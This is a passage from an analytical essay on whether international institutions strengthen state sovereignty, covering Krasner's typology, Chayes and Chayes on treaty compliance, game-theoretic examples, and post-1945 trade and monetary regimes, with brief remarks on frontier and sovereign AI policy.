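# Do International Institutions Strengthen State Sovereignty? The New-Sovereignty Argument and Frontier AI

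## What sovereignty means and the claim that institutions can add to it

Sovereignty usually means a state's supreme authority over its territory and people. International institutions appear to reduce that authority, since a state that ratifies a treaty accepts rules it may not drop at will, and sometimes inspectors or judges it did not appoint. Some lawyers and political scientists nonetheless make what is called the new-sovereignty argument, that membership can leave a state more sovereign than before because institutions help it achieve things its society expects but it can no longer achieve alone. The argument applies to trade rules and nuclear inspections as much as to proposals for joint control of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

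A treaty leaves a state with fewer choices, so it is hard to see how signing one could make the state more sovereign. International lawyers have long replied that making a binding promise is itself a sovereign act. Hans Blix, who later ran the International Atomic Energy Agency, wrote in 1970 that treaty obligations express a state's sovereignty and do not limit it. But he also likened sovereignty to a bundle of competencies and granted that commitments "nibble at the sovereignty" of the state that makes them. Perez (1996), in *Who Killed Sovereignty?*, finds both remarks in a book by the political scientists Michael Ross Fowler and Julie Marie Bunck, who contrast the view of sovereignty as a single chunk, which a state has whole or not at all, with the view of it as a basket whose contents differ from state to state. If sovereignty is a chunk, a state that signs a treaty is exactly as sovereign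 as it was. If it is a basket, the state has given something up, and whether it gained anything of the same kind in return depends on what else the basket can hold.

### Four senses of the word

Stephen Krasner, an American political scientist, sorted the contents in *Sovereignty: Organized Hypocrisy* (1999). Philpott (2001), in *Usurping the Sovereignty of Sovereignty?*, rejects much of that book but thinks no scholar has offered a better catalogue. It has four entries:

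- International legal sovereignty is recognition by other states, which brings the right to make treaties and join organisations. Taiwan has an independent government and lacks this recognition.
- Westphalian sovereignty is freedom from outside interference in how a state governs itself. A government that accepts the International Monetary Fund's conditions for a loan gives some of it up.
- Domestic sovereignty is a government's authority inside the state together with its ability to make that authority felt. For more than a decade the United States had the authority to ban alcohol and could not make the ban work.
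- Interdependence sovereignty is control over what crosses the border, such as money, goods, people, pollution and disease. A state that cannot keep out an infection travelling by passenger jet is short of it.

A state can have one of these without the others. India sat in the League of Nations while it was still a British colony.

The list rests on a distinction between authority and control. Krasner (1997) points out in *Pervasive Not Perverse* that the police have the right to make arrests but may still fail to control crime. Recognition and Westphalian sovereignty concern authority, interdependence sovereignty concerns control, and domestic sovereignty concerns both.

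Legal freedom is a state's right to decide without being bound by outside rules or bodies, which is close to Krasner's Westphalian sense of sovereignty. Effective control is a state's actual ability to achieve the outcomes it seeks on its territory and for its people. The sovereignty cost is the legal freedom a state gives up when it accepts a rule, an inspection or an outside decision. The puzzle is then no longer a contradiction. A government uses its recognised right to make treaties to give up some legal freedom, and it may gain effective control in return, though it may also gain nothing, or less than it gave up.

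Philpott does not accept that interdependence sovereignty is sovereignty, because it involves "mere power, not constitutional authority". If he is right, a state that joins a regime exchanges sovereignty for power, and the new-sovereignty argument is misnamed. His objection is fair as a point about legal usage, but by his own account the oldest sense of the word, which he traces to Hobbes and Bodin, already combined authority with effective control. The label also matters little, as long as nobody adds authority and control together and calls the total sovereignty.

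Krasner argues that very few states have ever had territory, autonomy, recognition and control all at once. The United States is his clearest example of one that has, and he counts almost all the others as semi-sovereign. He also suspects that popular accounts of globalisation exaggerate how much control states have lost, since national policies on welfare and taxation still differed a great deal in 1997. The claim that states can no longer do something alone therefore needs evidence, issue by issue.

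### Membership in good standing

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes named the argument in *The New Sovereignty* (1995). They held that, for most states, sovereignty now consists in membership in good standing in international regimes, which are the rules, procedures and organisations through which states govern an issue together. The publisher's summary, carried by the bookseller Schweitzer Online, equates sovereignty with "the status of a recognized actor in the international system", a status that requires "membership in good standing".

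Chayes and Chayes wanted to explain why states comply with treaties. A government that needs many regimes cannot risk looking like a bad member of one. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) had already described a case. In 1989 the members of the convention on trade in endangered species banned commercial trade in ivory. Any member could lawfully opt out. The United States and several European governments pressed Japan, a major ivory trader, hard not to do so, and there was talk that the members would refuse Japan's offer to host their next meeting. Japan gave way on the last day of the conference. The head of its Environment Agency supported the decision "to avoid isolation in the international community".

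The episode shows that standing matters to governments. It does not show that Japan gained control over anything, since a club can strongly influence members who get little from it. The new-sovereignty argument has to go further than the book that named it and show that states gain control over outcomes. Protecting the ozone layer is one example. A small country that bans ozone-destroying chemicals at home has fully used its legal freedom, but it barely changes how much ultraviolet light reaches its people because most of the damage comes from elsewhere. Jackson (2003) has this sort of problem in mind in *Sovereignty-Modern* when he writes of circumstances that demand action no single state can satisfactorily carry out. If a treaty gets the large producers to stop, the small country gives up a freedom it had little use for and gets an outcome it could not have reached alone.

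### Why states break treaties, and what to do about it

Chayes and Chayes concede that nobody can measure how far states keep their treaties in general. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no sensible way to score that record. Chayes and Chayes therefore adopt the working assumption that states tend to comply. They find this plausible because officials have no time to reconsider every obligation, ministries run on rules, and governments feel bound by what they have signed and bargain for years over a text so that it will suit them. They think wilful breach is rare and attribute most apparent violations to three other causes.

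Ambiguous treaty rules can make it unclear whether a state has complied. Under the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union could place early-warning radars only on the periphery of their territory. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, and it was debatable whether that counted as the periphery.

Lack of capacity is another reason states fail to meet treaty obligations. Any government can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but cutting emissions from power stations and cars takes laws, technical staff and money. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits ozone-destroying chemicals and requires members to report how much of them they consume. Four years after governments signed it, only about half of the members had fully met the reporting requirement. Most of the others were developing countries that could not produce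 the figures without technical help.

Judging the ozone regime's members in 1985, 1987 or 1990 alone would also have made them look worse than they were. The regime began in 1985 with a promise to cooperate on research. In 1987 governments agreed to halve their consumption of the main ozone-depleting chemicals by 2000, and in 1990 they agreed to end it by that year.

If these are the usual causes, punishment does not address most of them. Chayes and Chayes prefer to manage the problem through better ways of settling disputes over what a treaty means, technical and financial help, and enough openness that a state falling short has to keep explaining itself. Their main example is a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, some 700 kilometres inside the border and pointed across Siberia. The Soviet government insisted that the radar was for tracking objects in space. American officials raised the matter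 for years, and Moscow eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. The treaty stayed in force throughout.

Some of their cases involved more pressure than the theory suggests. The United States tied the Krasnoyarsk dispute to progress on future arms agreements, and Japan joined a temporary halt to whaling only after the United States threatened trade sanctions. States can also comply fully with a rule that is too weak. Members of the whaling convention kept to its quotas, but the whale population still crashed because the quotas were too high. A record of compliance is therefore poor evidence that a regime gave its members control over anything they cared about.

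### Social purpose

The political scientist John Ruggie used the term social purpose for what a society believes state power should serve, such as employment, health or safety. In an essay on the post-war economic order, published in a 1983 volume that Krasner edited, he argued that power can explain why strong states build an international order but not what they put into it, which comes from social purpose. Western governments after 1945 wanted both open trade and a welfare state at home, a compromise Ruggie called embedded liberalism. Raustiala (2000), in *Sovereignty and Multilateralism*, already treats the phrase as famous. In the new-sovereignty argument, social purpose determines which gains count, so a treaty does not make up for a loss by giving a government more power over something its people never asked for.

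Societies rarely agree on their purposes, though, and somebody has to speak for them. Perez argues that both schools forget this. In his view, defining sovereignty as state autonomy serves the soldiers and bureaucrats who run most states, while redefining it as membership serves "transnational scientific and cultural elites", and both definitions leave out individuals. This criticism is stronger against *The New Sovereignty*, a theory about how states behave, than against an argument that starts from social purpose, provided one checks whether the purpose came from the society or only from its negotiators.

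### The new sovereigntists and sovereign AI

Despite their name, the new sovereigntists oppose the new-sovereignty argument. They are mainly American critics who see international law as a threat to self-government. Jeremy Rabkin, who wrote *Why Sovereignty Matters* (1998), is one of the best known. Their worry is much older than the label. The opening chapter of *The Sovereignty Wars* (Brookings, 2017) recounts how Americans debating whether to join the League of Nations asked if membership was compatible with the Constitution, if it would expand or constrain the country's freedom of action, and if it would help or hinder American influence in practice.

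Freedom of action and influence could have gone up as well as down. But added influence does not answer the constitutional objection of a citizen who thinks the wrong people are now making the law. Jackson finds the old idea of sovereignty outdated, but he accepts part of this objection. He notes that treaty bodies develop their practice over time and may then claim to bind members that opposed the change. A member's consent when it signed the treaty does not cover such later changes.

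Sovereign AI is a policy of building or controlling AI models, chips or data centres at home to depend less on foreign suppliers. A government with this policy seeks effective control through ownership, whereas in the new-sovereignty argument states gain it through membership in international institutions. A government can try both approaches at once.

### Four questions for any regime

Jackson would ask which level of government should hold a given power, and why, instead of arguing over the word "sovereignty". Whether a regime has added to a state's sovereignty depends on the answers to four similarly practical questions.

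1. Had the state already lost effective control? If it could still reach the outcome through its own laws, joining brought a cost and no gain of the kind the argument promises.

2. Did the regime restore some control, and at what sovereignty cost? The whaling quotas are the warning here. The evidence has to concern outcomes, and the cost has to include powers that the regime's own bodies acquired later.

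3. Did the state help choose the purpose and the rules? Krasner, as Philpott summarises him, separates agreements that rulers enter freely and expect to gain from, even at the price of some autonomy, from coercion and outright imposition, which leave the target worse off. Much real bargaining falls somewhere between. In the negotiations on the law of the sea, Chayes and Chayes report, a caucus of land-locked and badly placed states that included Switzerland, Uganda and Bolivia held a crucial position. A new American administration could still derail the result after more than ten years of talks.

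4. Did governments accept the bargain in word and deed, by joining, ratifying, complying and staying? A signature alone is weak evidence, since some governments sign human rights treaties to please an audience and have little intention of carrying them out. A missed target is weak evidence of rejection where the government lacked the means to meet it. Staying says more, especially where leaving is easy. The United States could quit its arms control treaties with Moscow at short notice, and the Reagan administration, which sent Congress a long list of alleged Soviet violations, never seriously pursued withdrawal.

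## How joining an institution could increase a state's control, and the objections

A ratified treaty is a written record of the legal freedom a government gives up, but there is usually no such record of when it lost the ability to keep out a neighbour's pollution or regulate a company that could move abroad. *Rethinking the Sovereignty Debate in International Economic Law* (Raustiala, 2003) discusses a group of theories based on this difference, which hold that changes in the international system, or in a country's own politics, have already compromised its sovereignty. On this view, institutions such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) make the erosion "more legible", which may be why they are blamed for it, but they also help the state regain what it lost.

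A new member's position should be compared with its actual position before it joined, which may have been much weaker than its legal position. That still leaves the question of how accepting a rule gives control back. There are at least five explanations, and some are much more convincing than others.

### Five ways to gain control

Climate change, like damage to the ozone layer, causes harm across borders. Raustiala notes in a 2000 essay that even the United States cannot stop it alone. A treaty lets each government make its emissions cuts conditional on everyone else's. In *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism* (2009), Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik describe a general form of this exchange, in which states harmed by a foreign government's policies gain influence over those policies and give up some discretion at home.

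Such treaties can require states to give up little sovereignty. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases set different targets for different countries. France had to cut its emissions to 8 per cent below their 1990 level, while Iceland could let its own rise by 10 per cent. A treaty's secretariat can also be small. When Raustiala wrote, the Montreal Protocol's had about ten staff, compared with 500 at the WTO's. But a treaty that constrains states only slightly may also achieve little, and even if only a treaty could solve a problem, a particular treaty may not have solved it.

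Joining an institution can also help a state regulate firms that could move abroad. If a state wants strict safety rules for an industry, the firms may threaten to move to a neighbouring country. The government still has the right to pass the rules, but it may lose jobs and tax revenue. If the neighbour adopts the same rules, moving there would no longer let the firms avoid them. Keohane and colleagues count regulating multinational corporations among the goals that governments cannot achieve alone. This only works if the regime covers enough of the places the firms could move to. The argument also assumes that the firms really would move, and they have an interest in exaggerating how likely that is.

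A state can also lose control to interest groups at home. A sugar tariff costs each shopper a little and earns a few growers a lot, so the growers lobby and the shoppers do not. The economist Jan Tumlir thought a treaty could correct this. If governments promise each other not to discriminate against foreign goods, ministers can no longer offer the growers a tariff as part of a political deal. He is credited with calling protectionism "a constitutional failure". The law professor John McGinnis took the idea further in 2000, arguing that organised minorities are the main threat to sovereignty and that the WTO protects the majority from them. But he thought environmental and human rights treaties increase the power of the state, and therefore of the interests that capture it.

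In his essay replying to McGinnis, Raustiala found the argument deeply flawed. WTO law does much more than forbid discrimination. For example, it requires governments to base their food-safety measures on a scientific risk assessment, and Australia lost a case about imported salmon because its assessment relied too much on "unknown and uncertain elements". Business groups already use trade policy to their own advantage, and voters who accept higher prices for the sake of health or the environment are not necessarily victims of a lobby. Tumlir's constitutional language is also risky. Howse and Nicolaidis (2003), in *Enhancing WTO Legitimacy*, warn that describing the WTO as a constitution is likely to make its critics more fearful.

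It is also unclear how much of this self-binding needs an international institution. In 1934 the United States Congress passed the Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act, which let the president negotiate tariff cuts with other countries one at a time. Congress thereby moved tariffs some way out of reach of the lobbying that had shaped earlier trade laws. Gartzke and Naoi (2011), in *Multilateralism and Democracy*, point out that this was a domestic law. If a legislature can tie its own hands, an international body adds only whatever makes the knot harder to undo. (The tariff cuts did depend on deals with foreign governments, so the Act was not quite a solitary effort.)

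Governments sometimes lack control because they lack knowledge. A health ministry that cannot test a new food additive will struggle to regulate it, and one that shares laboratories or data with others may do better. Keohane and colleagues argue that specialised bodies improve the evidence behind decisions and make false claims harder to sustain. But relying on these bodies can also reduce a state's control, in ways that are easy to overlook. The international food standards in the Codex Alimentarius are not binding by themselves, but WTO rules presume that a national measure that follows them is lawful. When the experts revise a standard, they therefore change what WTO members can safely do, even though nobody has signed a new treaty. Distant experts may also know less than local officials. Gartzke and Naoi make this point by quoting Keohane himself, who had written with Elinor Ostrom about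 the damage governments do when they ignore local knowledge.

Finally, a member gets standing and often a vote. Chayes and Chayes stressed standing, but the vote is easier to connect with control. The parties to the Montreal Protocol can extend its rules by majority, so each party helps decide what the others must do, but it can also be outvoted on what it must do itself. Standing can also matter without a vote. A country whose exports suffer from a foreign law has no representatives in the parliament that passed it, but it can bring a case at the WTO.

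Gartzke and Naoi doubt that these votes are worth much. The formal rules of the United Nations and the International Monetary Fund protect the states that were powerful when the rules were written. Other scholars have studied foreign aid as a way of "buying" votes at the UN and at the International Whaling Commission. A government that trades its whaling vote for aid benefits from the aid but gains little control over whaling.

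### An illustration with two states

In an invented example, two states, A and B, each choose strict or lax rules for an industry that can move between them. The numbers measure how far each society gets what it wants, with A's result first.

| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A is lax** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better with lax rules whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B is strict, and 1 instead of 0 if B is lax. B faces the same choice, so both governments sensibly use their legal freedom to be lax and get 1 each, although both would prefer 3. A treaty that binds them to strict rules gets them 3 each. Each gives up the right to be lax and the chance of getting 4, but that chance was never worth much because it required the other state to stay strict against its own interest.

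After signing, A is still tempted to cheat, because as long as B keeps to strict rules, A can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by quietly relaxing its own. The treaty therefore needs a way to detect this and a penalty that lowers A's payoff by more than 1.

On the other hand, the two states may not need a treaty. Suppose they face the same choice every year, and each would respond to a breach by going lax permanently. A state that cheats gains 1 this year and loses 2 in every later year, so staying strict is better if each year's result counts more than a third as much as the previous year's. Two patient governments that can observe each other could reach 3 through that threat alone. If they cannot observe each other, they might need only an inspectorate. In either case, they already had more control than the one-off version of the example suggests.

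If A is home to the leading firms, its numbers change. It now gets 5 if it alone is lax, 4 if both states are lax, 3 if both are strict and 0 if it alone is strict, while B's numbers stay the same. Without a treaty both are lax, so A gets 4 and B gets 1. If a treaty makes both strict, each gets 3. A loses 1 and B gains 2, so A has no reason to join unless B compensates it. Any transfer between 1 and 2 leaves both better off, and a transfer of 1.5 splits the gain equally. The transfer might be money, access to B's market or a concession on an unrelated matter.

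A already had the outcome it liked, and it gave up some of its legal freedom in exchange for compensation. That is a reasonable deal, but A has not recovered control over anything. The new-sovereignty argument therefore explains why B wants the treaty, but not why A signs it.

A payment large enough to get A to sign is not enough to get A to comply. If B stays strict, A gains 2 by going lax (5 instead of 3). B would not be willing to pay that much, so A comes out ahead in the short run even if B stops paying at once.

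### Joining at a loss

A third state, C, gets 1 as long as no regime exists. If other states create one, C gets 0 as a member and minus 1 if they shut it out. A small exporter could be in this position if its two main customers agreed to open their markets only to each other and to whoever accepted their terms. C joins because 0 is better than minus 1, so it ends up worse off than before even though nobody forced it to sign.

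In *Ruling the World*, the political scientist Lloyd Gruber calls the other states' advantage in such a case "go-it-alone power". Many of the states that benefit from the regime would still benefit without C, so C cannot stop them by staying out. Gruber applies the idea to European monetary union and the North American Free Trade Agreement. Rosecrance, in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, praises him for new insights into why states join institutions, but disagrees with his explanation of why institutions have multiplied and grown stronger.

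Joining the regime raised C's control from minus 1 to 0, but its control would be 1 if nobody had created the regime, so a defender and a critic of the regime can both cite accurate figures. The new-sovereignty argument is about the effect of membership, so C's case strictly confirms it, though few people in C would find that persuasive. An assessment needs to compare C's current position both with its position outside the existing regime and with its position if the regime had never been created.

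The case of C also makes it harder to infer anything from a state's decision to stay. The working paper behind *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism*, by Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik (2007), includes the common defence that governments consented to their treaties and generally keep the right to withdraw, though leaving might make them worse off. C would stay even if it had the right to leave with a month's notice, because the regime itself has made leaving harmful to it.

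### Whether control counts as sovereignty

Philpott's objection that control is not authority applies to all five mechanisms, even where a state clearly gains control, and *Sovereignty, Lost and Found* makes a similar distinction. Someone worried about a state's legal authority may reasonably feel that a fall in pollution does not address their concern.

One reply uses the legal sense of sovereignty. In *International Delegation and State Sovereignty*, the law professor Oona Hathaway (2007) divides sovereignty into four properties: the authority to govern, the supremacy of that authority, its independence and its territorial reach. Delegating decisions to an international body mainly puts pressure on independence. Hathaway accepts this tension but thinks the new sovereigntists exaggerate it because they forget that states consent to delegation. Many delegations also let a state achieve goals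 it could not otherwise achieve, which increases its authority in the longer run.

She also objects to the broad definition of "sovereignty costs" used by the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, which counts even differences in outcome on particular issues. Read literally, it means that every treaty that works has a sovereignty cost. The criticism is fair, but Hathaway goes rather far in the other direction when she suggests that a treaty takes away little or no sovereignty if it delegates nothing to an international body. A government that has promised strict rules has given up the right to adopt looser ones, even if it has delegated nothing.

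Lawyers have long replied that a binding promise is itself a sovereign act. Keohane and colleagues sharpen this reply by arguing that refusing on principle to make such promises is "self-defeating and arbitrary", meaning that a nation that rules out delegation has fewer options than one that considers it. This is a good answer to people who reject all delegation, but it does not show that every delegation leaves a state with more sovereignty than it had.

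An example from Raustiala suggests that the critics have a point about the word "sovereignty". He observes that giving up sovereignty can be empowering, and cites the creation of the United States, in which the states handed powers to a federal government and were collectively better off. Virginia benefited, but it is no longer a sovereign state in world politics. A transfer of powers can evidently go so far that the people gain control but their state no longer has it. Most treaties transfer far less, but anyone who claims that a regime strengthened a state should still be able to say what the state itself can now do.

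### Whose control it is

The two-state example gives each state a single set of results, as if everyone in it wanted the same thing. Moravcsik (1994), in *Why the European Union Strengthens the State*, drops this assumption. By "the state" he means the executive (the head of government or the responsible minister). He argues that international cooperation shifts power inside a country towards the executive and away from parliament, interest groups and voters.

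He calls the four resources through which this happens initiative, institutions, information and ideas. Ministers decide what to negotiate about, and parliament gets a finished text that it can accept or reject but not amend. The procedures for foreign policy leave less room for debate than those for ordinary laws. Only people in the meeting know what the other governments would have accepted. A minister can defend an unpopular measure as a contribution to European unity.

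Phelan's *Does the European Union Strengthen the State?* cites an example from the political scientist Robert Putnam. At the Bonn summit of 1978, Germany and Japan agreed to stimulate their economies, and the United States agreed to reform its energy policy. In Germany, the central bank and the chancellor's coalition partners strongly opposed a stimulus, but the package deal allowed the chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, to manoeuvre them into supporting it.

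Moravcsik thinks that governments may form "executive cartels", in which each helps the others to loosen the constraints they face at home. In extreme cases, an executive might welcome limits on national sovereignty even if it gets nothing from other countries in return, because the limits strengthen it against its domestic opponents. If so, a government may sign a treaty that makes its society no better off. The 1995 version of his paper has a more accurate title: *Why international cooperation strengthens national executives*.

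Phelan finds the four mechanisms persuasive in general but doubts that they explain much in Europe. European governments already dominated their parliaments in ordinary domestic business, so integration cannot explain that power, and strong executives may even have made integration possible. He proposes measuring the additional effect of cooperation by comparing how a country makes policy on European matters with how it makes other policy. This is a sensible way to help separate the effect of integration from executive power that already existed, but it does not address parliament's limited influence in both areas.

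Moravcsik did not regard the shift as simply bad, because an executive with more freedom can adopt policies that help many people a little but hurt a powerful group a lot. Tighter parliamentary control might prevent those policies, which is why he called the democratic deficit a dilemma rather than a problem. Tumlir had praised much the same effect. But a treaty that protects a minister from sugar growers also protects the minister from parliament, and whether the public gains depends on whether the minister or parliament was closer to what the public wanted.

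### The effect on democracy at home

Raustiala worries more about the loss of democracy than about the loss of sovereignty. He traces the loss of democracy to two features of international institutions. "Generativity" is their ability to produce new rules after a country has joined, and "insularity" is their lack of openness and of participation by anyone outside the executive. A treaty with fixed rules, which the legislature has read and approved, raises few concerns compared with an institution that keeps making rules behind closed doors.

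He places the WTO near the middle, but closer to the troubling end. In 1998 its Appellate Body considered an American restriction on shrimp imports that was meant to protect sea turtles. Trade law has an exception for "exhaustible natural resources", but the people who drafted it some fifty years earlier were almost certainly not thinking of turtles. The judges decided that living creatures qualified, which in effect made a new rule. In the same case, however, they made the process more open by accepting written arguments from non-governmental organisations.

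Domestic courts also make law in a rather closed way, and few people object. But legislatures can overrule them without the consensus among governments that is needed to reverse a WTO ruling. The United States also gave its federal agencies broad rule-making powers in the twentieth century, but subjected them to judicial review, congressional oversight and rights of public participation. Raustiala objects that governments have created international bodies with similar powers but without such checks. He would keep these institutions and fix their procedures.

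Keohane and colleagues think that critics compare international institutions with an idealised picture of national democracy. In their "constitutional" conception, democracy means that the people as a whole can govern themselves "on due reflection, over the long run". This requires elections, but also limits on special interests, protection for minorities and well-informed debate. Democracies routinely entrust such tasks to courts, central banks and other bodies that voters do not control directly, and an international institution may also perform them. Keohane and colleagues admit that participation can suffer, and they would accept an institution that degrades democracy only if its benefits clearly outweighed the damage.

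Gartzke and Naoi reply that this confuses good government with democracy. A country could have sound policies and secure rights without being democratic, because the defining feature of democracy is that government responds to the popular will. They also doubt that international bodies are less vulnerable to special interests. A lobby that has captured a national government will try to capture the institution that overrules that government, and will try harder the more the institution matters. Most such institutions hold no competitive elections in which voters could punish this capture. They cite research which found that multilateral aid was no better than bilateral aid at avoiding corrupt governments.

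The two sides disagree about who benefited from a WTO ruling against European restrictions on genetically modified crops. Keohane and colleagues had used it as an example of consumers gaining access to cheaper food. Gartzke and Naoi argue that it could equally be a victory for wealthy American producers at the expense of consumers who may bear a health risk.

In *Constitutional Democracy and World Politics*, Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik (2011) reply that their critics misquoted them. They had described popular *participation* as one value among several, but their critics quoted them as saying this about *representation*. The difference matters because a rule that stops a small group from dominating policy may reduce participation and still make the outcome more representative. They also deny having claimed that international institutions always help, and point to their own criticism of the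 UN Security Council's antiterrorism measures. Finally, they borrow a distinction from James Madison, who called an organised interest a "faction" only if it worked against the rights of others or the interests of the whole community. Exporters who lobby for free trade want profits, but they may offset a bias towards protection. The distinction is less useful for the modified crops, where people disagreed about what was in the community's interest.

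Keohane and colleagues agree with their critics that international institutions create winners and losers as well as public goods, so interest groups have every reason to pressure these institutions. They call this the most important point in the critique and leave open when such institutions are easier to capture than an established democracy acting alone. To find out, they suggest comparing, within a single issue, how a country's democratic institutions work by themselves and how they work under international rules. The exchange contains no such comparison, only examples that support different conclusions.

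## Trade, money and European integration after 1945

In the 1930s governments were free to devalue their currencies, ration imports and block payments abroad, and many did. The monetary order split into five blocs, and measures that protected jobs in one country often led to job losses in another. The new-sovereignty argument is strongest for the rules on trade and money that governments wrote after 1945, partly because they remembered what had happened when they acted alone.

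Few of them wanted to go back to the older order either. Under the gold standard, a central bank promised to exchange its currency for a fixed amount of gold. *Taking Embedded Liberalism Global* (Ruggie, 2003) notes that Victorian governments put the external value of their currencies ahead of employment at home, and that this became harder as politics grew more democratic. The League of Nations nonetheless pressed for a return to gold in the 1920s, and several eastern European countries suffered great social hardship from following its advice. In 1944 the economist Ragnar Nurkse wrote that the task was to find a currency system "compatible with the requirements of domestic stability".

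### How the monetary rules protected domestic policy

In *International regimes, transactions, and change* (1982), Ruggie explained how embedded liberalism differed from both earlier orders. Trade and payments would be open to many countries on common terms, unlike in the 1930s, but governments would manage their own economies, unlike under the gold standard.

A country that keeps buying more abroad than it sells runs short of foreign currency. Under the gold standard it had to tighten credit at home until people earned less and bought fewer imports. The negotiators at Bretton Woods in 1944 put what the economist Richard Cooper later called a "double screen" between such a shortage and the domestic economy. The first screen was a short-term loan from the new International Monetary Fund (IMF), and the second was a change in the exchange rate.

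Under the *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* (1945), each member declared an official value for its currency and kept market rates within 1 per cent of it. A member could propose a new value to correct a "fundamental disequilibrium". The Fund could not object if the member's changes totalled no more than 10 per cent of the original value. For the next 10 per cent the Fund could object but had to answer within 72 hours if asked, and for larger changes it could take longer. It had to agree to any change that was necessary to correct the disequilibrium, and it could not refuse because of the member's "domestic social or political policies". If a full-employment programme had drawn in too many imports, the government could devalue and keep the programme. A member that devalued over a valid objection could lose access to the Fund's money.

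Governments could also control capital movements. A government that cuts interest rates to create jobs gives investors a reason to move their money abroad, which pushes the currency down. With a fixed exchange rate and no controls, the central bank soon has to raise rates again. The articles even allowed the Fund to ask a member for controls if the member would otherwise use Fund loans to finance a large outflow of capital.

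The International Monetary Fund began with less money to lend than Britain wanted. John Maynard Keynes, Britain's negotiator, proposed an overdraft facility of $25 billion to $30 billion. The United States first proposed $5 billion and eventually agreed to $8.8 billion. As the only major creditor, it had the most to lose from generous lending.

### How the trade rules did the same

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947 names full employment as an aim in its preamble. Its main rule was that a tariff cut offered to one member had to go to all of them. It also banned import quotas, but it contained a good many ways out:

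- Article XII let a government restrict imports to protect its currency reserves. This covered shortages caused by its own full-employment policies.
- Article XIX let it suspend a tariff concession when a surge of imports threatened to injure domestic producers.
- Article XX let it restrict trade to protect health, public morals or exhaustible natural resources, among other things, if it did not discriminate arbitrarily.
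- Article XXVIII let it renegotiate a tariff promise.

Two-thirds of the members could also release a member from any obligation, and no government had to cut tariffs at a fixed pace. The economist Jacob Viner remarked in 1947 that there were few free traders left and that "no one pays any attention to their views".

Members used this freedom, sometimes broadly. After the unrest of 1968, France imposed emergency import measures, although its reserves were strong and it only feared a payments problem. It asked its partners for "sympathy and understanding", which they gave, and it soon dropped the measures.

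The rules clearly left room for employment and welfare policy, but it is harder to show that they created the jobs. Ruggie claims only that they provided a permissive environment. The IMF lent little until well into the 1950s, and the early tariff rounds had modest effects. Western Europe had overcome the worst of its post-war problems by the time trade and payments opened up substantially. The trade that followed does fit the bargain, though. Between 1955 and 1973, about two-thirds of the growth in manufactured trade among industrial countries took place within Western Europe or within North America. Much of this trade was in similar products, which is less likely to wipe out a whole industry than competition between very different economies.

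The rich industrial states of North America and Western Europe and their close allies wrote most of these rules, but they did not have equal influence. The economist Peter Kenen thought that the monetary rules would have looked much the same without American dominance, because governments broadly agreed on them, but that non-discrimination in trade needed American "muscle". Britain still kept about 70 per cent of its preferences for imperial trade in the 1947 talks. The United States also used the Marshall Plan and its occupation of Germany and Japan to moderate labour movements and encourage the exclusion of Communist parties from government. Although the rules protected a government's freedom to choose its social purpose, American pressure had already narrowed that choice.

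Fixed exchange rates lasted until the early 1970s, when speculative capital flows had become too large for governments to resist. Ruggie sees floating rates as a new way to serve the same purpose, because they gave domestic policy some protection from those flows, though less than their advocates had promised. In a later essay, he adds that capital became more mobile partly because the post-war arrangement had succeeded. The regime therefore helped weaken one of the forms of control it was designed to protect.

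### Whether trade rules need to set labour and environmental standards

A government that has promised low tariffs can undo part of that promise by, for example, loosening the labour rules for its own factories so that they undercut imports. The trade regime could prevent this by setting minimum standards for everyone, but members would lose a good deal of legal freedom. In *Domestic Policies, National Sovereignty, and International Economic Institutions*, the economists Kyle Bagwell and Robert Staiger (2001) argue that such standards are unnecessary. They start with governments that have made no trade agreement. Each sets its tariffs too high, because foreign exporters bear part of the cost by lowering their prices. But it has no reason to distort its labour or environmental standards, since it can already use the tariff to shift costs to foreigners.

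The temptation arises when a treaty limits only tariffs. Bagwell and Staiger would therefore protect market access, which is roughly how much a country will import at a given world price, and let each government choose how to provide it. Article XXIII of the GATT already lets a member bring a "non-violation" complaint when another member's policy change takes away access the first had negotiated, even if the change broke no rule.

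In a hypothetical case, a country buys 100 pairs of shoes, 60 made at home and 40 imported. It loosens its labour rules, so its factories sell 70 pairs and imports fall to 30. The exporting country complains, and the importer cuts its tariff until imports return to 40. This restores the exporter's sales while letting the importer keep the labour rules it wanted.

Suppose the country instead tightens its labour rules, so that its factories sell only 50 pairs and imports rise to 50. Raising its tariff until imports fell back to 40 would leave the exporter where it started, but the country's tariff promise forbids this. The existing rules therefore help a government that wants weaker standards more than they help one that wants stricter ones. Bagwell and Staiger would allow the tariff increase, which is why they conclude that efficient rules would give governments "more sovereignty, not less".

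The result depends on some strong assumptions. The model has two countries, two goods and perfect competition, and it leaves out enforcement. One country's standards affect the other only through prices, so the result does not cover greenhouse gases or other harms to a global commons. Efficiency is measured by each government's own objectives, so policies can be efficient even if a government cares nothing for its workers.

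Real governments would also have to work out how much a new labour law had changed imports. This difficulty may help explain why only 14 of more than 250 proceedings under Article XXIII between 1947 and 1995 centred on non-violation complaints. None of the 14 was explicitly about labour or environmental standards. Bagwell and Staiger reply that the right to complain may restrain governments even when nobody uses it, which is plausible but hard to check. Bagwell and Staiger (2019) later claim that good design can minimise the tension between sovereignty and international goals, and "sometimes in principle" eliminate it.

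Standards can also be too strict. In *International Trade and Domestic Regulation*, Staiger and Sykes (2009) find that large countries may impose discriminatory product standards on imports once they can no longer raise tariffs. Under some conditions, they may set inefficiently strict standards even when discrimination is illegal. Staiger and Sykes think current trade law limits discrimination fairly well but does relatively little to prevent inefficiently strict standards that don't discriminate. This leaves governments legal freedom to set such standards.

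### The change in 1995

The WTO took over the GATT in 1995 and added agreements on services, food safety, patents and many other subjects. *Global Governance and the WTO* (Guzman 2004) describes a shift from rules that prohibited trade measures to rules that required governments to act.

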